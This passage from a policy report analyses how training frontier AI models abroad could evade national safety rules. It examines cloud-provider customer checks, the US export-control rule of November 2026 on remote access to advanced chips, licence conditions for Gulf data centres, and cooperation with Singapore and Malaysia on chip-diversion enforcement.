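|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 15 days | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | A very large cluster for a short time |
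| All at once | 90 days | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | Heavy traffic with other sites |

Training at one provider after another avoids having to keep distant sites synchronized. The developer only has to move a checkpoint five times, which takes minutes on a fast link. But it needs a huge cluster at each provider, so Heim and colleagues recommend that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total. A run that just reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days averages 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the developer would compute at almost five times that rate at each provider. A rate limit wouldn't catch a developer that uses all six providers at once, though the traffic between sites might reveal it. Companies that serve models to millions of users also compute at high rates, so exceeding the limit should prompt questions but not count as proof of a violation.

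Providers could also compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals to two companies only the names on both their lists. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, and want the authorities to publish guidance. Providers should compare their customers' beneficial owners, since a developer can easily give each provider the name of a different subsidiary. A developer could still hide a run by placing enough of it with foreign operators outside the scheme.

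### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, a KYC duty can work well because the regulating country has authority over the provider. But the 2024 proposal would have missed an American developer that rented computing power in its own name. To cover Case A, a statute has to include domestic customers and the foreign subsidiaries of domestic cloud companies.

In Case B, the provider is foreign and has no duties to the home country unless it is reselling a domestic company's capacity. So the home country has to put the duty on the developer, as the September 2024 proposal did. The home country could also require the developer to rent only from operators that agree by contract to keep records and show them to the regulator.

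In Case C, the duty covers the foreign developer if the operator is a domestic company or resells a domestic company's capacity. It would have covered Tencent's lease from Oracle but not ByteDance's cluster at Aolani, where the United States has to rely on its control of the chips.

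## Using chip export controls to govern remote use abroad

Since November 19, 2026, the United States has used its control of advanced chips to restrict which companies may rent them, even when the chips are abroad and foreign-owned. The restriction depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters, so it strongly constrains Chinese developers but does little to stop American developers from training abroad to avoid an American safety rule.

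### How US law follows a chip after its sale

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and technology, and they keep applying after the first sale. Nvidia shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export. A distributor sending that server on to Malaysia is a reexport. If the Malaysian buyer later sells it to another company in Malaysia, or starts using it for a different purpose, that is an in-country transfer. Each step may need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), depending on the item, the country, the recipient and the use.

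Most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a product made abroad as subject to US law if its maker used certain American technology or equipment. The version for advanced computing chips applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that scope in November. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Norway is therefore subject to the EAR, though the shipment may not need a license.

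Some license requirements depend on the item's destination. Others, called end-use controls, depend on what someone will do with the item or for whom, and they can apply even in countries where the same chip could otherwise be sent without a license. An end-use control normally applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which includes being aware that such use is highly probable.

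BIS aimed its October 2022 controls mainly at China. A year later it extended some of them to countries such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because it had seen Chinese companies use third countries to obtain or access restricted items (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). It also began requiring a license to ship advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. It later became important whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented the chips.

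### The gap for rented computing power

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any item to the user.

The Biden administration tried to limit this in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). The rule required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners, including Norway, that were exempt. Most other countries had national caps, and orders below 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year needed no license.

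One part of the Diffusion Rule would have affected Case A. A large American cloud company could get a general authorization to build abroad if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and the exempt countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. According to CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulation, the count included the chips of the company's parents and subsidiaries, so it couldn't avoid the limit by creating a new subsidiary. The rule would still have allowed offshore training. A company with 2.3 million H100-equivalents could have placed 163,000 of them in Malaysia, enough for the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and far more in Norway.

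The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A matching foreign direct product rule extended this control to weights that developers produced abroad on controlled chips. This was new for offshore training, because the law would have controlled the result of the run as well as the hardware. But the controls governed where the weights went next, not how the developer conducted the run. They would not have stopped an American company from bringing weights home from Norway, because export controls don't restrict imports.

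BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally repealed it, including its control on model weights.

The House took a different approach in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026), the bill went to the Senate and had not become law by November 22. If it hasn't passed when a new Congress takes office in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

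### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted without waiting for the Senate. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect on publication while the public could still comment, in this case until January 19, 2027. Its main provision, § 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer an item when all of these are true:

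- The item is an advanced AI chip, a server containing one, or related software or technology.
- It is going to a data center outside the United States.
- The data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power.
- That access is for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.
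- The supplier knows this.

No license exception applies, and BIS decides each application case by case. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported. The rule therefore does not affect a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia.

An operator can't avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The count covers "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't help either. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content often fall outside the EAR under its de minimis provisions, but resellers who know of the restricted use can't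 rely on those provisions.

The rule also covers access through intermediaries. If a Singaporean company rents a cluster in Thailand and trains a model for a Chinese company, the computing is still "for" the Chinese company, even though it never uses the cluster itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule extends even to a customer that only takes part in training a model for a restricted company, or provides a model to one.

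If an operator buys chips for European customers and takes on a Chinese tenant two years later, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. The operator then needs a license, even though the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. This duty applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that played no part in the original export. Suppliers must warn buyers about it when they ship chips without a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

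A supplier has to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone based in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This closes much of the gap that BIS's January 2024 proposal on identifying customers left for foreign operators such as Aolani, because Aolani depends on suppliers that now need to see its customer checks.

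Nvidia can add its own contract terms. Tom's Hardware has reported that Nvidia is cracking down on foreign clouds that rent its chips to Chinese customers. During a shortage, an operator that wants next year's chips has a strong reason to accept such limits, regardless of how a court might rule on BIS's powers.

Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. A pending application won't be enough. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which would hurt an operator that already has all the chips it needs less than one planning to expand.

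An exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. The data center must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exception could be very valuable to ByteDance, whose core business is recommending videos. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS will need a way to check that they are used only for recommendations.

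### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers this gives

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The threshold of 12 million therefore equals about 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would also exceed it. With H100s at 40% utilization, 90 days of training yields

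758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Renting this cluster for 90 days would provide about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold and one forty-third of that needed to reach SB 53's. A developer using only this cluster would need nearly 13 months to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach SB 53's. At Amazon's posted price of $5.97 per chip-hour, the 90-day rental would cost about $10 million.

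| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 A100s (the hard-drive case, if they were A100s) | 12 million | 1.0 |
| 2,400 H100s (the same case, if they were H100s) | 38 million | 3.2 |
| 33,000 H100s (10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days) | 515 million | 43 |
| 36,000 B200s (ByteDance at Aolani, as planned) | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The rule would thus apply to runs far smaller than most safety rules cover. That suits its purpose of limiting how much computing power Chinese companies get. A safety regulator does not need to look at a $10 million run unless something else about it is worrying.

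TPP also differs slightly from Epoch AI's measure. A B300 counts as 3.4 H100s under TPP but about 2.5 based on Epoch's data, probably because the B300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic and TPP uses a chip's best result at any precision. A customer just below the threshold therefore gets about a quarter less ordinary training compute from B300s than from H100s.

The threshold limits capacity at any one time, but not the total computing a customer does over a year. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of five unrelated data centers and have enough chips for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. It could use them for separate experiments without difficulty. If it connected them for a single run, BIS could argue that the five sites had become linked data centers, although the definition seems to be meant for operators' networks more than for a customer's own software. Herbert Smith Freehills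 Kramer says it is unclear whether an operator has to add up the chips used by unrelated Chinese customers. If it doesn't, ten small Chinese companies could each rent 750 H100s in the same building without a license.

### Licenses for five countries

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the use. BIS chose these five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and it can add others. It treats the United Arab Emirates separately. The requirement could catch smuggled chips and chips for false customers, which a rule based on a supplier's knowledge of the use might miss.

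A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need the destination license if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the products, their TPP, the parties and the destination. This exclusion doesn't apply to the end-use control in § 744.24. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the end-use control has no exception for data centers that American companies operate. Oracle could ship chips to its own data center in Malaysia without the destination license, but it would still need a license under § 744.24 to rent 100,000 of them to Tencent.

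### Did BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the movement of items. WilmerHale argues that the November rule appears to go further and regulate a service, in which foreign companies rent computing power to other foreign companies. BIS's conduct supports that criticism. It told the cloud industry for years that its rules did not cover such services, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority.

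BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips. Under an end-use control, a supplier needs a license because of what the buyer will do with the item, which may well be to provide a service. The rule's preamble calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". As for the bill, an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

The reply works well for new shipments, where BIS is deciding whether to allow a chip to be exported, but it is weaker for chips that are already installed. The EAR's definition of an in-country transfer already included a change of use before this rule. But a data center that takes a new customer is still renting out computing power, and a court might not accept that the customer's nationality changes the use. The 90-day provision looks weakest because, as WilmerHale points out, the rule doesn't identify which prohibition those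 licenses would lift.

Courts are unlikely to settle the question quickly. The Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual procedures for judicial review of agencies, so a company may have to break the rule, or face a penalty, before it can challenge it in court.

BIS now reads the October 2023 words "for an entity" to cover chips sent to a data center where a Chinese company has remote use of more than half of the computing capacity. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble adds that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to the companies that receive the chips. BIS advises anyone who violated the control to disclose the violation voluntarily.

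Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". The assertions are hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014, which BIS hadn't clearly withdrawn, and with Nvidia's public statement that the rules were designed to allow foreign clouds to serve Chinese customers. They may still have a considerable practical effect even if BIS never wins a case, because operators that already rent most of a site to one Chinese company now have a reason to negotiate.

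### Industry's objections

Much of the industry's case dates from the dispute over the Diffusion Rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected to worldwide licensing with country-by-country quotas, and said the controls applied to mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The November rule addresses part of this by setting a cluster threshold, exempting one commercial use, and dropping the quotas. Portugal had a cap under the Diffusion Rule, but an operator there can now buy any number of chips for customers outside the restricted countries.

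WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low, at less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders. That comparison is a little misleading because the old figure limited what a buyer could receive in a year without a license, whoever its customers were, while the new one counts only the capacity that restricted companies can use.

A better objection is that operators have to check on their customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. This seems manageable for a dedicated cluster of thousands of chips, because the operator can ask while negotiating the lease. It is much harder where the rule covers "providing" models to a Chinese company. If a European developer sold access to its model to 10,000 businesses, the data center's operator would have to find out how many are Chinese and how much of the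 computing serves them.

Operators can also fairly complain that they must obtain a license within 90 days when BIS controls how long an application takes and nobody has defined the "significant volume" that triggers the duty. WilmerHale infers that BIS means the 12 million TPP threshold. BIS could use the comment period to settle the question in a sentence.

The government may also be divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. A company deciding whether to leave the Chinese market would want to know how long the policy will last.

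### Could export licenses carry safety conditions?

The November rule does not require a developer to secure its weights, test its model or tell anyone about a run. A license could require these things, because BIS often grants licenses subject to conditions. BIS's January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to use rigorous customer checks that prevent unauthorized remote access. It also limits shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The policy therefore governs who may use the chips remotely after the sale, but none of these conditions concerns the safety of a model.

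Export controls serve national security and foreign policy, so whether BIS could impose a condition probably depends on how closely the condition serves those purposes. A requirement to protect model weights against theft by a hostile state fits easily, as does a ban on helping anyone build biological weapons. BIS could plausibly also require notice of very large runs, since it can't judge the security risk of a run it doesn't know about. Requiring a full safety case and approval before training would be much harder to defend. It would look like general AI regulation under an export statute, and American courts have become skeptical of agencies that claim large new powers under old laws.

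BIS can attach a condition only where it requires a license, and most chips bound for Norway or Japan don't need one. Restoring the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement would solve that but would draw the same objections as before. A narrower rule could copy § 744.24 but replace its headquarters test with a size test. Suppliers would need a license if they knew that a data center would provide any single customer with more than 515 million aggregate TPP, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. They would not need one if the customer filed a notice of its training runs and met a security standard. BIS could extend the requirement to chips already abroad by treating a change of use as a transfer, if the courts accept that interpretation.

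The legal argument for this design is stronger if American law imposes the same duties on training runs at home. Otherwise, an American developer would face a security standard in Norway that it didn't face in Virginia. BIS might justify the difference by citing the greater risk of theft abroad, but the developer could reply that the standard should then depend on the site's actual security. If there were a domestic rule, the condition would just keep developers from avoiding it by training abroad.

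Congress could also apply a domestic training rule directly to American companies wherever they train. That would be simpler, and it wouldn't depend on a chip seller in Taiwan finding out what its buyer's tenants are doing. Export license conditions would be most useful for foreign developers, over whom Congress has little other power. They could also help with American developers who use foreign subsidiaries, because the data center operator would have its own reason to ask for proof of compliance.

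Allied governments would probably resent American safety conditions on, say, a French company training in Portugal, and some buyers would look for chips elsewhere. Few other countries have enough control over the supply of advanced chips to adopt this approach.

### Cases A, B and C

The table applies the November rule as it stands. "Foreign operator" means a company with no American parent that owns its own chips.

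| Arrangement | Does § 744.24 require a license? | Does the five-country rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: US developer, US operator, Norway | No | No |
| Case A: US developer, US operator, Malaysia | No | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| Case B: US developer, foreign operator, Norway | No | No |
| Case B: US developer, foreign operator, Malaysia | No | Yes, for new chips |
| Case C: Chinese developer, foreign operator, Malaysia | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, for new chips |
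| Case C: Chinese developer, US operator, Malaysia | Yes, above the threshold | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| Case C: French developer, foreign operator, Norway | No | No |

The rule therefore covers Case C well when the developer is Chinese but hardly covers developers from friendly countries, though a safety regulator may care about both. In Case A, the government would at least learn from the monthly reports where American companies are installing large clusters in the five countries, but the reports cover hardware, not training runs. In Case B, a foreign operator in Malaysia needs a license for new chips even if all its tenants are American, so BIS could add security conditions there without a new rule, although an American developer could avoid them by choosing Norway instead.

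On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers in other countries. WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reports that he hadn't yet told his staff about the idea and that it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce it. IBTimes UK adds that he cited no legal authority for it, although Congress could pass such a tax.

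A tax on American-owned sites abroad would raise the cost of training there, but for a developer that values a day at $27 million, each $100 million of tax would offset only about four days of delay at home. The tax could also reduce safety. An American developer that rents from a foreign operator would not owe it, so the tax would push developers from Case A into Case B, where the government has no authority over the provider.

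## Attaching conditions to chip licences for the Gulf states

The Gulf states have the money, land and energy for very large data centres, but they need American permission to buy the chips. Since 2025 the United States has used that dependence to bargain over who runs the data centres, who may use them and what the host country gives in return. A government that wanted to enforce safety duties through chip licences would probably start from agreements like these. So far, the public terms mostly concern China, theft and investment.

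### The bargain

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States agreed to cooperate on AI. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return it gained access to Nvidia's chips.

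BIS first approved American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to use the chips in the UAE. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department also approved sales to two Gulf companies: G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund had launched that May. Each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

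If a GB300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, as a B300 does, each company's allowance is equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. That many chips could complete a training run at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over a month, or the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five and a half months.

Approvals have since become much larger. On November 23, 2026, the United States announced that it would allow 300,000 advanced chips to go to Qatar, according to Wilkins in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*. Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centers in Qatar, and the rest are for QAI, a Qatari state company. QAI's 100,000 chips alone could complete the example run in 58 days if they are as fast as B300s.

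### What exists at Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. People often confuse the two, including when they cite the price. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the UAE's AI minister put the whole campus at more than $30 billion, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt. The Reuters version is more plausible because it matches the usual cost per gigawatt elsewhere.

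The first 200 megawatts of Stargate have seemed close to opening for most of 2026. In February, a contractor said that the buildings were up and that electrical and mechanical work was under way (Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that the first chips had arrived and the site would start "very soon" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). In June, officials promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year (Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). But in late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found it unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and in November Epoch AI still listed no working capacity there.

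### Who may receive the chips

The most detailed public terms are in a BIS rule of July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Suppliers still need a license to send advanced chips to the UAE, unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list includes:

- UAE government agencies and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
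- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies can apply. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days and considers how well the applicant has complied with export rules. The rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain's suppliers still need licenses.

Only G42's and Core42's approvals for license-free access expire around April 2027, although The National describes the UAE's access as a whole as ending then. To keep their approvals, the two companies must either become American companies or apply again. The rule doesn't define what would make them American. The definition matters for offshore training because the United States could regulate an American G42 directly as a cloud provider, wherever its data centers are.

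The November 2026 rule on remote access kept this arrangement. Holland & Knight explain that it requires a license for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. BIS probably had to spell this out because, for the most powerful chips, the July rule had relied on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was repealing. Preapproved entities are still subject to end-use controls, including the new one on remote access. G42's suppliers would therefore need a license for chips going to a data center that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

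It is less clear whether a company that rents the chips counts as an "end user" who must be on the list. If renters count, Amazon couldn't use license-free chips in Abu Dhabi to train Anthropic's models until BIS approved Anthropic, which isn't on the list. If renters don't count, the list limits who may hold the chips but does little to limit who trains on them. The November rule's preamble describes a customer with more than half of a data center's computing capacity as the center's primary "remote end user", which suggests BIS might count at least the largest tenants.

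### Which conditions are public

The individual licenses contain further conditions, but the public knows them mostly by subject.

| Subject | What is public |
|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the site | The approved list for the UAE; American owners for up to two-thirds of Qatar's chips |
| Barred customers | Chinese and other restricted companies above 12 million TPP, unless BIS grants a license |
| Physical and network security | "Rigorous" requirements for G42 and Humain, with no published standard |
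| Audits | A BIS export control officer in the UAE; no published schedule of site inspections |
| Reporting | A duty to report, with no published list of contents |
| Chinese equipment | G42's promise to divest from Huawei; Humain's promise not to buy from it |
| Investment in the United States | Pledges of $1.4 trillion by the UAE and $1 trillion by Saudi Arabia |

The Saudi figure comes from Qazinform's *U.S. approves AI chip exports to Saudi and UAE tech firms*. It reports that the kingdom raised its pledge from $600 billion in the same week that Humain got its approval. NDTV Profit carried a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the November 2025 approvals declined to describe the security conditions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said only that his company had met "very strict conditions" for its own approvals.

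BIS was more open about an earlier program. In 2024 it offered to preapprove foreign data centers. Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight* reports that four US departments had to agree to each approval, and that the host government might have to give security assurances and help arrange on-site reviews. BIS abolished the program in the November rule.

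BIS could publish the duties it attaches to a licence while keeping floor plans secret, since those would help an attacker. A developer deciding where to train can't take account of conditions it hasn't seen, and a legislature that hasn't seen them can't tell whether they would achieve what a training-stage rule would.

### Training or serving users

Most known uses of Gulf data centers involve inference, the running of trained models for users. Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, planned to use Saudi Arabia as a global center for inference, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that Humain's cloud was serving Saudi government and business customers by September, and that Adobe was moving data captioning there. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described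 Stargate UAE as a way to connect the country's agencies and companies to advanced models. The UAE's ambassador expects the campus to serve about half the world's population.

Press reports mention training mainly as something planned. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* describes a Saudi site of more than 500 megawatts where xAI would eventually train and run its Grok models. It also mentions up to 150,000 chips that Amazon would operate in Riyadh, also for training and running models. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports plans for a further 50 megawatts of Nvidia's next generation of chips for an unnamed American client, starting in June 2027 if the parties reach final agreements. It describes the client's intended use only as "advanced AI workloads".

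This should give a safety regulator little reassurance, because the chips that serve users can also train models, and an operator can reassign them without new construction.

### What the war changed

In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September, Amazon's status page still showed disruption to its cloud services in the region. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

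The UAE is now rethinking the campus. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to continue with extra protection and the rest to become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground and with air defenses. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy but less suitable for a single large training run.

A developer can protect its weights from a missile strike by regularly copying them to another country, but it would still lose the chips. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance of losing six months and values each day at $27 million. The expected loss is about $240 million, or 80% of the $300 million that the earlier example allowed for all the extra costs of moving. The loss would be smaller if the developer could find other chips sooner, but that is difficult in a shortage.

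Neither Reuters nor The National gives a price for insurance. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be worth about $6 billion. Raising the annual premium by 1% of that value would add $60 million a year, or $15 million over a 90-day run, which is small beside $1 billion in rent. An insurer that excluded war damage altogether would be a bigger problem, because lenders might then refuse to finance the building.

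Saudi Arabia has been exposed too. A Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people in October, and the kingdom postponed its main investment conference days before the event. An analyst quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) thinks the Saudi AI industry will take longer to become profitable because of the war. He also says that Humain's sale of a 49% stake to Aramco, the state oil company, could mean Humain is struggling to attract private money.

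### Diversion, theft and safety

The July rule does not require anyone to test a model, give notice of a training run or prepare a safety case. Its stated aim is to keep sensitive technology from adversaries. Bloomberg's sources likewise described the wider agreements as a way to prevent diversion. The secret conditions may go further, but nobody has reported that they do.

Measures against chip diversion have some value for safety, because a data center that controls who enters, inspects its equipment and checks its customers is harder to steal model weights from. But these measures would not stop a tenant that passed every check from training a dangerous model there.

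BIS could add safety terms to these licences fairly easily. It already decides what each entity on the UAE list may receive, so it could require operators to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and meet a published standard for protecting model weights. G42 must reapply by April 2027, which gives BIS an early opportunity to add these terms.

### How long the leverage lasts

A supplier's leverage depends on how many chips the buyer still wants. Humain's November 2025 agreement with Nvidia mentions up to 600,000 chips over three years, according to Amwal, while Semafor reports that Humain expects to need 400,000 over four. Its first approval covers 35,000, between 6% and 9% of those totals. In Abu Dhabi, the first 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned campus. Saudi Arabia and the UAE therefore have strong reasons to keep their promises for several years. New generations of chips should prolong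 this, because a site that can't upgrade will gradually lose customers.

The United States has less leverage over chips that are already installed. It can refuse to send more, but no court has tested BIS's claim that it can control changes in how exported chips are used. If the United States introduced a safety duty only after a campus had all its chips, the host could keep training on them. It is better to put the duty in the first licence and to make approvals expire before the chips wear out. BIS made G42's approval expire in this way, but set no end date for the eight American companies.

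The bigger weakness is that the United States also wants things from the Gulf. The July rule cites the UAE's role in the war against Iran and its investments in America. BIS also promised to look favorably on exports involving MGX, an Emirati AI investor. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says that Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Each of these gives Washington a reason to avoid a dispute over safety terms. The US government eased the UAE's license requirements before the campus opened, which suggests that it valued the partnership more than keeping its leverage.

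### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, the July rule lets the listed American companies use chips in the UAE without a license, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to. It could write duties into the list instead. In Saudi Arabia, BIS could attach conditions to the licenses for Amazon's planned chips. But since both the developer and the operator are American, it would be simpler for Congress to regulate them directly.

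Licence conditions help most in Case B, where the home country normally has no authority over the operator. If Humain had to report large runs as a condition of getting chips, the United States would learn about an American client's large runs even if the client had rented through a foreign subsidiary. Stargate UAE could be Case A or Case B for OpenAI, depending on whether an American partner or G42 runs the machines. A European government whose developers train in the Gulf has no comparable chips to withhold, so it would need American help.

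Case C includes the Gulf's own developers, such as Core42, which makes the Jais models, and the university in Abu Dhabi behind K2 Think. It also includes foreign tenants such as Mistral, a French developer that has agreed to work with Humain. License conditions could apply to all of them through the operator. A UAE government agency training its own model would be the hardest to reach, because its license-free access has no expiry date.

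## Relying on host countries: enforcement in Southeast Asia

Conditions on chip licenses give the United States some influence over a foreign data center, but only the host country can enter the building without the owner's consent, seize the machines, force the operator to hand over records, or put people on trial there. Singapore and Malaysia have used some of these powers since early 2025 to find out where servers with Nvidia chips went. Their experience gives a fair idea of how much help a regulator could expect in enforcing a safety rule, though neither country was enforcing one.

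### What only the host can do

CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations in February 2025 while investigating server sales. According to The Sun's *Singapore adds charges for two held in server fraud case*, police seized 42 devices, including phones and laptops, and sought bank statements to trace the money. By July 2026 they had also blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. American agencies could not have taken these steps in Singapore by themselves.

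A foreign agency usually needs the host country's agreement even to inspect a site. On June 24, 2025, BIS officers visited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, with local police for a post-shipment verification, which checks whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be.

Such visits can fail even when everyone agrees to them. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* describes an American indictment of three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men diverted about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China and staged fake equipment to pass inventory audits. The company was not charged. An inspector who can return without warning, open the servers and compare serial numbers with the seller's records is much harder to fool. Normally, only the host country can send such an inspector.

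### Singapore prosecutes the false statement

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export rules. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this on November 24, 2026, but added that companies must not use Singapore to get around American controls, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. His government is discussing a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", mainly with information that Singapore shares. Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* quotes a minister's earlier promise to help foreign customs authorities "to the extent our law permits".

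Singapore does prosecute fraud. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), officers of three related companies, the Aperia Group, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Prosecutors say this was false. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore suspects that Malaysia wasn't their final destination.

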